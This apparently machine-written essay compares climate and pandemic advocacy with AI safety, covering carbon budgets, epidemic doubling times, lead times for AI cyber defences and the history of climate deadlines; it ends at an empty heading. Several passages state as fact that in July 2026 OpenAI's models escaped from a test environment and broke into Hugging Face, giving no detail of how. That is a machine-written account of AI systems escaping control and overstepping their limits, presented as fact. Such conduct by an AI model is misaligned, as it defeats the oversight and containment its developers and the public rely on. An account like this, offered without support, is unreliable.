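# Timing lessons for AI safety from climate and pandemic advocacy

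## The three campaigns and what counts as a timing error

Climate advocacy, pandemic preparedness and AI safety are efforts to get governments to act against a harm before most of it arrives. AI safety, the youngest, consists of the researchers, campaigners, funders and officials who work to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence. People inside and outside the field have begun to ask what it can learn from the other two, whose misjudgements about when to act are now documented.

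### Climate advocacy since 1988

Some scientists suspected as early as the 1950s that burning fossil fuels could seriously warm the planet. Global warming became a political issue on 23 June 1988, when the NASA climatologist James Hansen told a US Senate committee that greenhouse warming had already begun. In 1992 governments signed the UN climate convention, promising to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate but accepting no binding cuts in emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave rich countries binding targets. Talks on a successor ended at Copenhagen in 2009 without a treaty. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target, with a shared aim of holding warming well below 2°C and trying for 1.5°C. The United States left that agreement on 27 January 2026 (Zaelke, *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*). In September 2026 the UN Environment Programme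 announced that the world could no longer avoid passing 1.5°C. In *The Unbearable Bleakness of "Inevitability"* (2026), the journalist Amy Westervelt objected that people keep calling such outcomes inevitable when different choices would avoid them.

Most of this effort went into mitigation, which in climate policy means cutting emissions to limit warming. Adaptation means reducing the damage from a change that happens anyway, for instance with sea walls or heatwave plans. Campaigners long avoided adaptation, but some now put it first. Read (2026), in *Adaptation*, describes a British strategy that leads with local resilience because distant emissions targets mean little to most people.

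### Pandemic preparedness since 2003

Preparedness means watching for new diseases, stocking medicines and protective equipment, and writing and rehearsing plans before an outbreak, so that the response can start quickly. Its modern history starts with SARS, a coronavirus that spread to more than two dozen countries in 2003 and killed nearly 800 people before health workers contained it. In 2005 governments rewrote the International Health Regulations, which require countries to report outbreaks that may cross borders and to maintain the means of detecting them. Fear of bird flu in the same years led many countries to write influenza plans. The 2009 influenza pandemic was milder than planners had feared. Ebola then killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa between 2014 and 2016, after a slow international response.

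The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 an international emergency on 30 January 2020, but many governments outside East Asia did little until March. The organisation later estimated that there were about 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. In May 2025 its member states adopted a pandemic agreement but left for later talks the hard question of how countries share virus samples and the vaccines that companies make from them.

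### AI safety from the forums to the UN

Concern about machines more capable than people began among a few researchers and on internet forums. In *Is AI safety the new climate change?*, Dahlgren dates the field's growth beyond that fringe to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. ChatGPT brought the subject to the general public at the end of 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Two months later the heads of leading AI companies signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the danger from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Governments began to hold AI summits, which produced mostly voluntary commitments.

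In 2026 the argument became loud and public. Just before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, the UN's scientific panel warned that policymakers may not get the evidence they need until it is too late to act on it, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*. That same month OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In September Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, warning that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Six days later Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called the companies' self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient", according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026). By the end of the month world leaders at the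 UN were calling for restraint in the race to superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any person. In a *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed the calls and asked for practical measures to follow.

The organised movement is still small, despite growing public concern about AI. Dahlgren cites surveys in which the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in September 2025. But Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the whole crowd at one San Francisco protest in 2026 would have fitted into a couple of commuter-train cars.

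Much of the argument within AI safety is about AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, such as doing the work of the best human researchers. The climate and pandemic campaigns have no exact equivalent. Climate scientists can measure warming as it happens and project it from emissions. Pandemic planners know that another outbreak will come but can't usefully predict when. People in AI safety are forecasting an industry's progress, and they disagree about how to measure it.

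### Too early, too late, or for the wrong event

People make a timing error when they act too early, too late or for the wrong event, judged by what they could have known at the time.

The American swine flu programme of 1976 is a case of acting too early. After a new strain killed one soldier at Fort Dix in New Jersey, President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population. Making the vaccine was sensible, but officials could then have stored it until the strain showed signs of spreading. Instead, they began injecting people that October and reached more than 40 million, although the epidemic never came. They stopped in December after reports of a paralysing illness among the vaccinated.

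Climate adaptation came too late. In 1992 Al Gore, the climate movement's best-known politician, dismissed faith in adaptation as a kind of laziness, and by 2008 he had changed his mind. That sixteen-year gap matters because of lead time, which is the time between starting a measure and having it work. If a flood barrier takes fifteen years to plan and build, and the flood is ten years away, a barrier started today will be finished five years too late.

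Britain's pandemic planners started in good time but prepared for the wrong event. Their plan before 2020 was for influenza, and the virus that arrived was a coronavirus, which behaves differently.

Most arguments about timing go wrong by treating a bad result as proof of a bad decision. Suppose a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent a loss of £50 million that has a one in ten chance of happening. The expected saving is £5 million, so the precaution is worth buying, even though nine times out of ten it will look like a waste. The 2009 influenza pandemic was roughly such a case. Manufacturers needed months to produce a vaccine, so governments had to order it before they knew how severe the disease would be. It proved mild for most people, and several countries were left with millions of unused doses and a public dispute about overreaction. A government that had ordered nothing would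 have saved money that year, but the saving would not have made its decision any wiser.

The 1976 programme fails this test because officials passed up a cheaper way to keep their options open. The 2009 orders pass it on the whole, although in both cases the public saw an expensive vaccine and no catastrophe.

### What earlier comparisons concluded

The fullest recent comparison is *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate campaigner who spent the summer of 2026 reading about AI and found the arguments oddly familiar. Three of its five lessons concern timing.

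One lesson is that climate advocates "built a cliff that wasn't there". The 1.5°C target focused attention and gave campaigners something to hold governments to, but many people came to see it as a point of no return. When 2024 became the first full year above it, advocates had to explain quickly that all was not lost. The campaigner sees the same habit in disputes over when artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) will arrive, and suggests looking for preparations that would be useful under any forecast. A second lesson is that the climate movement treated adaptation as surrender, and that AI safety may be neglecting the equivalent work of helping society absorb shocks. The third is that climate advocates overestimated how much change a crisis can bring. Neither Hurricane Sandy in 2012 nor Pakistan's floods in 2022 produced change in proportion to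 the problem. Drawing on the philosopher Roman Krznaric, the campaigner argues that rapid change needs a crisis, a disruptive movement and ready-to-use ideas at the same time, and that AI safety lacks the movement.

The other two lessons are about allies and persuasion. Climate advocates dismissed China as an obstacle, and it now makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. They also relied on facts and fear when appeals to everyday concerns would have persuaded more people. On AI, the campaigner cites an Anthropic survey in which 64% of respondents worried about job losses and 27% about rogue AI.

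All this is one practitioner's recollection and should be weighed accordingly. The record also complicates the lesson about crises. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid global progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. It cites the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, after which governments agreed binding conventions on nuclear safety that Chatham House describes as blocked until then by the Cold War. This is compatible with the practitioner's view, since a crisis may be necessary without being enough. Neither view is a reason to wait for one. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), the campaigner Andrea Miotti wants governments to prohibit superintelligence before "another warning shot", meaning a limited, visible incident that shows a larger danger is possible.

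An older essay, Second Thoughts' *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* (2023), draws a more cheerful lesson from the same history and advises AI safety to "play a long game". It notes that solar panels cost about 400 times as much in 1975 as in 2023, and that almost none of today's remedies were practical then. Scientists, engineers and campaigners kept working anyway. When the US Congress was ready to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on clean energy in 2022, organisations that had worked for years on policy detail and political contacts could help write the law. The essay argues that AI safety should build such organisations now, win small victories, speak hopefully, and leave the final solution for later.

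That advice depends on there being time. The author assumed in 2023 that the serious risks lay in "the middle and long run", while granting that AI would probably move faster than the climate. Three years on, with models breaking out of their test environments, that assumption looks much weaker. *The current AI strategic landscape*, by a lifelong climate and equality campaigner, argues that a contest of the public and experts against companies and governments is slow at best, and that there is probably not enough time for it. Still, organisations' long lead times are a reason to start early, whatever the forecast. The 2023 essay quotes the writer Zvi Mowshowitz as saying that coordination has to begin while it still seems too early, because afterwards it will be too late.

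The same author also identified a weakness in the lesson about cliffs, three years before the campaigner drew it. Each tenth of a degree of warming does a little more damage, and most harms from AI, such as spam or lost jobs, may grow in the same gradual way, but loss of human control over an AI system might not. It could have a real threshold, and nobody knows where that threshold is. "Never talk about thresholds" would therefore be too broad a rule to take from climate politics.

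Comparisons with pandemics tend to be shorter, and they are often about mood. *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026), a column in The Spectator, says that London that September felt like London in February 2020, with everything still ordinary. Others argue that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. The most senior people to make this argument are Mary Robinson, a former President of Ireland and UN human rights chief, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who used to run the international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons. They make it in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), an essay in TIME. Robinson had already joined other former leaders in The Elders' *Elders and Future of Life Institute release open letter*, which asked governments for both a pandemic treaty and global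 rules on AI. These precedents show that governments can agree on such things, but also that agreement can take years. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came 23 years after Hiroshima, and the pandemic agreement came five years after COVID-19 began.

Josephine Schwab, who has worked in both climate and AI governance, argues in *What AI governance can learn from climate* that people working on AI policy are ignoring experience they badly need. A reader who manages a climate fund replied that many of the parallels were true but offered little to act on, and that they mostly showed how hard it is to act wisely on a fast-moving problem amid deep uncertainty and partisan politics. The complaint is fair and applies to much of this literature, because a parallel between two campaigns helps the later one only if it changes what someone does or when they do it.

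Schwab answered with three proposals: make tests of dangerous capabilities legally binding before a company may release a model, write treaties that are hard to leave, and work through the political contacts that climate groups already have. The first two draw on the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. In a forum discussion on Dlal's page, one commenter calls that treaty an exceptionally easy case because few factories made the chemicals and substitutes were readily available. Another replies that frontier AI also comes from a handful of companies. That reply doesn't address substitutes, and the 2023 essay doubts that safe AI will ever be cheaper than unsafe AI.

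Of the three proposals, the capability test bears most directly on timing, because it ties action to what a system can do, so people don't have to agree on a date. It needs a measure that stays stable long enough to be written into law, and Schwab admits that the pace of development has made such measures hard to set.

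## How much delay costs in each field

A month's delay barely changes the climate, but early in an epidemic it can multiply cases a thousandfold, because the two harms grow differently. Delay in AI requires a separate calculation, because the usual worry there is whether a defence will be ready before large numbers of people can use a dangerous capability.

### Climate: waiting uses up the budget

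Carbon dioxide stays in the air for so long that warming depends on the total amount people have ever emitted, and hardly on when they emitted it. Scientists can therefore estimate a carbon budget, which is how much people can still emit before warming passes a chosen level. If the remaining budget is B and yearly emissions stay flat at E, the budget lasts B/E years. If emissions instead fall from E to zero in a straight line, they average half of E, so the budget lasts twice as long, or 2B/E years.

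Suppose B is 400 billion tonnes and E is 40 billion tonnes a year. A straight-line cut can then take 20 years, with emissions falling by 2 billion tonnes each year. If governments wait five years while emissions stay level, they use up 200 billion tonnes. The remaining 200 billion allow a cut lasting only 10 years, two years less for each year of waiting, and emissions must fall by 4 billion tonnes a year.

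These numbers are close to real ones. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. In 2021 the IPCC, the UN's panel of climate scientists, estimated that the world could emit 400 billion tonnes from the start of 2020 and still have a two-in-three chance of keeping warming below 1.5°C. Nearly seven years of emissions have left about 120 billion tonnes of that, which is enough if emissions fall in a straight line to zero over six years.

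The harm from exceeding the carbon budget grows gradually. If governments wait five years and then still take the full 20 years to make the cut, they emit an extra 200 billion tonnes of CO2. The IPCC's best estimate is that each 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45°C, so the delay adds roughly 0.09°C. That warming lasts for centuries, but it grows in proportion to the delay, so a government that is already late still gains by starting now.

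The benefits of adaptation arrive on a different schedule, which de Bruin, Dellink and Tol (2009) tried to work out in *AD-DICE*. They started from DICE, a model of the world economy and climate by the economist William Nordhaus, in which an imaginary planner chooses how much to spend on cutting emissions. Nordhaus had included adaptation in his estimate of climate damage. De Bruin and colleagues made it a separate choice, so the planner also sets a level of protection, P, which is the share of damage that adaptation prevents. They estimated that this protection costs, as a share of world output, 0.115 × P^3.6.

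With that exponent, preventing twice as much damage costs about twelve times as much. Preventing all of it would cost 11.5% of world output, while the damage at 2.3°C of warming is a little under 2% of output by the same model's formula, so the planner never relies on adaptation alone. On average, the best level of protection prevents a third of the damage.

The study compared four policies: adaptation and mitigation together, each one alone, and neither. Doing both was best, and adaptation alone beat mitigation alone. Adaptation reduced costs more than mitigation did until about 2100, and mitigation reduced them more after that. Mitigation brought few of its benefits in the first 60 years, because the carbon cycle and the climate respond slowly. The best policy still started both right away, since the emissions cuts that protect people in the 22nd century have to begin long before then.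 A government that looked only at the near future would spend too much on adaptation and cut emissions too little. A follow-up paper, *How Harmful are Adaptation Restrictions* (de Bruin and Dellink, 2009), found that large overspending on adaptation can do serious harm, because each extra piece of protection costs more than the last.

The finding that adaptation alone beats mitigation alone is fragile. It depends partly on how heavily the planner discounts the future, and a lower discount rate shifts spending towards mitigation. It also assumes that adaptation pays for itself within the decade in which people buy it. That is reasonable for air conditioning or a new crop but, as the paper acknowledges, not for a sea wall. The analysis also leaves out irreversible events such as the collapse of an ice sheet, after which adaptation might be the only option. Both choices make waiting look cheaper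 than it is, because sea walls need an early start and only early emissions cuts can lower the odds of losing an ice sheet.

### Pandemics: waiting multiplies the cases

At the start of an outbreak, nearly everyone can catch the disease and each infected person infects several others. Cases double every D days, so delaying control measures by d days multiplies cases by 2^(d/D). If cases double every three days, a one-week delay means about 5 times as many and a two-week delay about 25 times as many. If they double every two days, roughly the rate that *The Effect of Large-Scale Anti-Contagion Policies on the COVID-19 Pandemic* gives for China without controls, a two-week delay means 128 times as many. The formula assumes that control measures work equally well whenever they begin, and it no longer holds once many people are immune.

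*Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (Pei, Kandula and Shaman, 2020) estimated what starting social distancing earlier would have achieved. It modelled 3,142 counties, with people commuting and travelling between them. For each day from 21 February to 3 May, the researchers fitted the model to reported cases and deaths to estimate how easily the virus was spreading in different places. Transmission fell after 15 March, when social distancing began in earnest. The researchers then reran the model to 3 May with the same sequence of falling transmission rates starting on 8 March, and again with it starting on 1 March.

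According to the final published figures in Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *COVID-19 Projections*, starting one week earlier would have avoided 601,667 confirmed cases (53% of the total) and 32,335 deaths (49%). Starting two weeks earlier would have avoided 91% of both. In the New York area, where the epidemic was worst, starting one week earlier would have avoided 73% of cases and 78% of deaths.

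Researchers have run similar exercises for England and China. *Estimating the effects of lockdown timing on COVID-19 cases and deaths* estimates that starting England's lockdown one week earlier would have reduced cases by 74%, and two weeks earlier by 93%. Yang and colleagues projected that China would have had 40,991 cases if controls had come five days earlier and 351,874 if they had come five days later, according to the review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*. The table converts each result into the doubling time that would produce it under the simple formula.

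| Place | Difference in start date | Cases differ by a factor of | Doubling time this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 1 week | 3.9 | 3.6 days |
| England | 2 weeks | 15 | 3.6 days |
| China | 10 days | 8.6 | 3.2 days |
| New York area | 1 week | 3.7 | 3.7 days |
| New York area | 2 weeks | 33 | 2.8 days |
| United States | 1 week | 2.1 | 6.4 days |
| United States | 2 weeks | 11 | 4.0 days |

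England fits the formula almost exactly. The United States as a whole fits badly, as expected for a country where the epidemic was at different stages in different cities. The American estimates also changed between versions. In the first draft by Pei and colleagues, acting one week earlier would have avoided 62% of cases, and two weeks earlier 84%. The size of the effect in any one country is therefore uncertain, but in all these estimates a week or two made a very large difference. In Germany, the growth rates estimated by Dehning and colleagues in *Inferring change points in the spread of COVID-19* imply a doubling time of about 2.4 days. According to the review, moving the measures by five days in their model changed total cases at least threefold.

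The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* estimates that locking down a week late led to about 23,000 more deaths in England by 1 July 2020. Delay also makes the remedy harsher. The inquiry concluded that if the government had brought in its milder restrictions before 16 March, the compulsory lockdown a week later might have been shorter or unnecessary. The same problem develops more slowly with climate, where a government that waits five years has to cut emissions twice as fast.

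None of this proves that officials should have known better. Pei and colleagues call their assumptions idealised, because real governments face uncertainty and economic worries, and people may not comply before they have seen the danger. But they also note that South Korea and Italy were already responding aggressively by the end of February, so an earlier start was plausible.

Officials were also working from outdated numbers. In the American model, people appeared in the statistics an average of nine days after becoming contagious. When cases double every three days, the epidemic grows eightfold in that time. The lag also hides a rebound when governments relax controls. The researchers projected that if states eased restrictions on 4 May, confirmed cases would keep falling for almost two weeks while infections were already rising again. Taking one week longer to respond to that rebound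 would lead to 23,110 more deaths by 1 July.

The rule that earlier is better has one exception. A lockdown that people can keep up for only a few weeks, and will do only once, prevents the most infections when it starts near the peak. If it starts early, most people can still catch the disease when it ends, and the epidemic resumes. Starting early is still better if a vaccine or a better treatment is on the way, because delaying infections is then valuable in itself.

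### AI: how early a defence has to start

In AI, the most capable models, known as the frontier, reach a dangerous ability, such as breaking into hospital computers unaided, b months before it becomes widely accessible. If a defence takes L months to build, work on it has to start L − b months before the frontier reaches that ability for the defence to be ready by the time access is wide.

Suppose that securing a country's hospital computers takes 24 months, and that a capability becomes widely available 6 months after the first model has it. To finish in time, the work must begin 18 months before any model has the capability it guards against. If the government waits until a company demonstrates that capability, hospitals will be exposed for 18 months, and each further month of waiting adds another. Waiting for a demonstration is safe only if the defence takes less time to build than the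 capability takes to spread, as it would if the defence took three months.

A useful guide to the length of b is the lag of open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run without the developer's supervision. *Open-weight models*, a page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists an average lag behind the best closed models of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. The May figure corresponds to 8 points on Epoch AI's index of overall ability. Epoch AI gives the average pace since September 2024 as 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the estimate depends somewhat on the method.

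Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the lag for hacking was six to seven months. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the same lag since 2023. Its latest estimate was four to seven months, down from six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Six months is therefore a fair, perhaps slightly generous, value for b.

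Changing b by a month or two makes little difference to a slow defence. If b falls from six months to four, the hospital programme must start 20 months ahead instead of 18. Halving the time it takes to build would shorten that lead by a year. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make a related argument in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They estimate that restricting access to advanced AI gains a few months at most, and conclude that governments should put their effort into resilience. For quick defences, though, a few months can decide whether they are ready in time. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did so for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

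Attacks like that are likely to get cheaper while defenders work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of performance falls 5- to 10-fold a year. If hacking followed the same trend, an attack that cost $1,000 when the 24-month hospital programme began would cost between $10 and $40 when it ended. That assumption is very uncertain, because the prices are for answering test questions, and estimates of the fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* cites an Epoch AI analysis that found yearly falls of 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance, and another that found about 3-fold on one mathematics test and 24-fold on a second.

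Two kinds of danger need a different value of b. Biological attacks also require materials, laboratory equipment and hands-on skill, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out, so not everyone who downloads an open model can immediately carry one out. This in effect makes b longer, and governments can lengthen it further by screening orders for synthetic DNA. When the danger comes from the frontier system itself, as when OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026, b is zero. The defence then has to be finished before the company trains or tests the model, so a 24-month programme has to start a full 24 months earlier.

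The AI formula also has a weakness that the other two lack. Scientists can estimate B, E and D from measurements, but the hospital programme has to rely on a forecast made 18 months ahead, and such forecasts have a poor record. However, preparing too late is worse than preparing too early. If the ability arrives a year sooner than forecast, hospitals go unprotected for a year. If it arrives a year later, the government has paid for a defence a year before it was essential, but better-protected hospitals are useful anyway. It therefore makes sense to plan such defences for the early end of the range. The argument is weaker for measures that do a lot of harm before they are needed, such as a ban on a useful product.

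### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formulas show how quickly the harm from delay grows, but not whether a government that acts late can still recover or how many people it will have to persuade.

A late response to an epidemic can still bring it under control, although it can't bring back the dead. Pei and colleagues estimate that in the New York area, each infected person was infecting fewer than one other on average by 10 April, less than four weeks after controls began. Late emissions cuts, by contrast, prevent further warming but leave most of the existing warming in place. AI could resemble either case, depending on who holds the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can restrict or withdraw it for every user within hours, but nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*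 that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers.

The number of people a government has to deal with also changes over time. *Notes from the other existential risk*, the climate campaigner's essay, suggests that AI may be more tractable than climate because it involves a handful of laboratories and a dozen or two states that matter, rather than billions of emitters. This is true at the frontier, where Epoch AI found that every model since 2023 came from the United States, with Chinese models seven months behind on average.

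It is much less true of any particular capability, because the number of developers who can match it keeps growing. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which cost at least $4.6 million in computing to train. Two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within about a year. A rule that needs the cooperation of a few American companies when a capability first appears needs Chinese companies too within months, and after a year or so it may have to cover people with a good home computer. Climate negotiations have always involved many parties, but in AI the number of parties grows while governments are deciding.

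The benefits of the hazardous activity also affect how much harm delay does. People object to pandemic controls because the controls stop them working, learning and seeing each other, not because they want the virus. AI companies sell a product that many people want, and they promise medical advances as well. Fossil fuels also brought large benefits by heating homes and powering most of the modern economy. The climate campaigner underrates those benefits in thinking that restraint is far harder to argue for with AI than it ever was with fossil fuels. The stronger argument is that AI is still spreading through workplaces, so each year of delay probably leaves more firms and workers depending on whatever a government later wants to restrict.

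The climate movement also had expert agreement, which AI safety mostly lacks. The campaigner notes that climate scientists spent years building a consensus that reassured policymakers, and that there may not be time to do the same for AI. Consensus speeds up action only when politicians also feel pressure to act. By 2001 the IPCC had concluded that human activity was changing the climate, but emissions kept rising. In March 2020, by contrast, all four UK governments received what the UK Covid-19 Inquiry calls clear and compelling advice to lock down, and they locked down while hospitals were at risk of being overwhelmed. AI safety has neither a settled scientific view nor a daily count of victims, so officials working on it have more reason than most to wait for something to go wrong.

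Late action on AI is easier to repair for two reasons. First, feedback is quick. In De Bruin and colleagues' analysis, climate mitigation takes some 60 years to bring much benefit, whereas engineers can change an AI model's safeguards, test the result and try again within weeks. Second, defenders can use AI too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, to help defend itself during the July break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Kapoor and Narayanan add that automated tools have for years been better than people at finding software flaws, and that defenders learned to use them well because they had deeper access to their own systems.

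Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same Next Web article, thinks Delangue overstates the case because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. This objection is strongest for the organisations that most need help, such as hospitals with old machines and no security staff. A large software company can tolerate a short delay because it can find and fix a flaw in days, but these hospitals can't. Restricting the model at its source can protect them only until an open-weight version appears, which took about four to seven months for hacking capabilities in 2026.

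## Campaigning on dated deadlines

A dated deadline is a public claim that action after a named date will be too late. Climate campaigners and public figures have issued dozens of these deadlines, and enough have passed to show what happens afterward.

People often confuse deadlines with thresholds, targets and forecasts. A physical threshold is a point past which a natural system changes abruptly or can't recover, such as the temperature at which an ice sheet begins to collapse irreversibly. It has no date, and scientists know only roughly where it lies. A policy target is a limit that governments choose, such as the 1.5°C of warming they chose in Paris. A forecast estimates when something will happen, ideally with a range. In 2018 the IPCC forecast that warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at the current rate. Campaigners turned this into a deadline by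 announcing that the world had 12 years left, which implies that action after that would be useless.

Some deadlines are sound. If a city needs a flood barrier by 2045 and the barrier takes fifteen years to build, work has to start by 2030. Anyone can check the subtraction, and it is clear that a later start would leave the city without the barrier when it needs it. Campaigners usually give a date without saying what it will be too late for after that.

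### How a temperature became a date

When governments promised in 1992 to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate, they didn't settle how much interference was dangerous. Scientists and officials considered measuring it by greenhouse gas concentrations, ocean heat or sea level, but came to favour average global temperature. From the mid-1990s 2°C was the usual limit, and the Paris Agreement added 1.5°C. *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) traces how the temperature limit then became a deadline.

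Around 2009, climate modellers began expressing a limit on warming as a carbon budget, an approach the IPCC adopted in its report of 2013–14. Research institutes in Canada and Germany then converted the budget into the time left at current emissions, and put the result online as clocks that count down by the second.

Each conversion made the message easier to grasp but hid more of the uncertainty. *Threshold, budget and deadline* (Asayama, 2021) describes the IPCC's "burning embers" diagram, whose colours darken from white to red as risks grow with temperature. The IPCC deliberately blurred the boundaries between colours because they rested on expert judgement, but some readers still took them for sharp limits. In 2001 experts rated the risk of events such as ice-sheet collapse as high from about 5.5°C, but by 2018 they rated it as high from less than 2°C. A carbon clock shows neither the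 blurred boundaries nor these revisions. It also counts down at a rate set by emissions, so it slows when emissions fall and stops when they reach net zero.

### What happened when the dates came

Campaigners and politicians set deadlines before anyone had worked out carbon budgets. In 2006 the British prime minister, Tony Blair, said the world had 10 to 15 years to act, and Al Gore said it had ten. On 1 August 2008 Andrew Simms and the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, announced that 100 months remained to prevent runaway climate change, and started a countdown clock.

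Simms's deadline passed on 1 December 2016. Within days, the geographer Mike Hulme pointed out in *Deadline-ism* (2016) that the climate had passed no tipping point that week, and that nobody would have known if it had. Simms had said only that the world "could" reach a tipping point by then, so the lack of one didn't disprove his claim. Other people were already offering new dates, including the end of 2020, 2036 and 2050.

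In June 2017, Christiana Figueres, who had led the UN climate secretariat through the Paris talks, and six other prominent figures set a more careful deadline in "Three years to safeguard our climate", published in *Nature*. They wrote that the Paris temperature goals would become "almost unattainable" if emissions rose or stayed level beyond 2020, and they listed what the world had to achieve by then. The legal scholar Jesse Reynolds checked the list in *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (Legal Planet, 2020).

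| Target for 2020 | Latest figure in mid-2020 |
|---|---|
| Global emissions falling | Falling, because of the pandemic |
| 30% of electricity from renewables | 26.4% (2019) |
| No new coal plants approved after 2020 | 68 gigawatts of coal capacity added in 2019 |
| 15% of new cars electric | 2.6% (2019) |
| 3% of buildings a year upgraded to near-zero emissions | Under 1.5% renovated to any standard (2019) |
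| $1 trillion a year in climate finance | $546 billion (2018) |

Reynolds found that the world had met none of the specific targets and was not on track to meet any. Some were met three years late, in 2023, when renewables passed 30% of the world's electricity and electric cars passed 15% of new sales. Meeting them after the deadline was still progress for the climate.

The central warning has held up better than the list. Figueres and colleagues were right about the Paris goal of 1.5°C but premature about the 2°C limit. By September 2026 the UN Environment Programme had given up on avoiding 1.5°C of warming. Staying below 2°C is still possible, at least in theory. The IPCC's 2021 budget for a two-in-three chance of doing so was 1,150 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020. About 870 billion tonnes remain, enough for emissions to fall in a straight line to zero over about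 43 years.

The most famous climate deadline came from the IPCC's 2018 report on 1.5°C. The report forecast that warming would reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052, 12 to 34 years away, with a central estimate of about 2040. Newspapers used the low end. The year 2030 also appeared in the report as a milestone, because holding warming to 1.5°C would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions to about 45% below their 2010 level by 2030 and reaching net zero around 2050. Neither use of the date meant that action would stop helping after 2030. Several scientists objected to the 12-year slogan, but it had already spread. In January 2019 the US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez said the world would end in 12 years without action, and in 2021 John Kerry said nine years were left.

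The first calendar year above 1.5°C came well before 2030. The World Meteorological Organization estimated that 2024 was about 1.55°C warmer than the late nineteenth century. That didn't breach the Paris target, which refers to long-term average warming, then put by the organisation at 1.34°C to 1.41°C. The climate didn't change abruptly after passing 1.5°C either. But the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had said in 2019 that "irreversible climate disruption" lay beyond 1.5°C, and campaigners who had repeated such warnings now had to explain why people should carry on. The warnings had exaggerated the significance of 1.5°C by treating it as a sharp threshold, but scientists had not exaggerated the warming itself, which is running towards the early end of the IPCC's range.

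### The case against deadlines

Hulme co-wrote the 2019 paper with four others, so its arguments and those in *Deadline-ism* belong to one school of thought. The paper's first argument is that governments are tempted to move a deadline if they can. For example, they can let warming exceed 1.5°C for a while and count the budget from the day the temperature comes back down, which adds years to the clock. Something like this happened at the 2025 climate talks in Belém, where governments spoke of limiting the size and length of any "overshoot". But emissions were already too high to avoid one, so governments would probably have needed the word even if nobody had built a clock.

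Asayama and colleagues also expect governments that are short of time to borrow more of it by using solar geoengineering, which means reflecting sunlight to cool the planet. This could hold the temperature steady while emissions continue, but the carbon dioxide would stay in the air, so the cooling would have to go on until someone removed the gas. The idea that scarcity leads to reckless borrowing comes from psychology experiments in which people played games with too little time or too few turns. Applying it to governments is a guess.

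A narrower worry is that a government focused only on the deadline will favour whatever meets it, fair or not. Asayama gives the example of closing the least efficient oil and gas fields first, which makes sense for the carbon budget, but some of those fields may be in very poor countries that need the money. The 2019 paper adds that deadlines could help justify authoritarian emergency measures, and that they mainly motivate people who are already worried while putting off everyone else.

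Its most serious charge is that deadlines damage scientists' credibility. Most climate damage builds up slowly or comes in bursts, so a named day will almost always pass uneventfully, and the public may then stop listening. It argues that the IPCC should say openly that the 12-year deadline was wrong, even at the risk of angering activists. Legal Planet describes the same problem in politics, where opponents use each missed date against climate advocates, and supporters who believed the deadline may decide there is no point in trying.

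Hulme's more basic objection is that deadlines rest the case for action on knowledge of the future that nobody has, when it should rest on care and duty. Hulme argues that it is never too late to do something useful. This is true of the climate as a whole, because each tonne of emissions avoided prevents a little more warming, but a government can still be too late to save a coral reef or finish a sea wall. The argument depends on harm growing gradually, and would be much weaker if applied to a danger with a real point of no return.

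### The forecasts that expired

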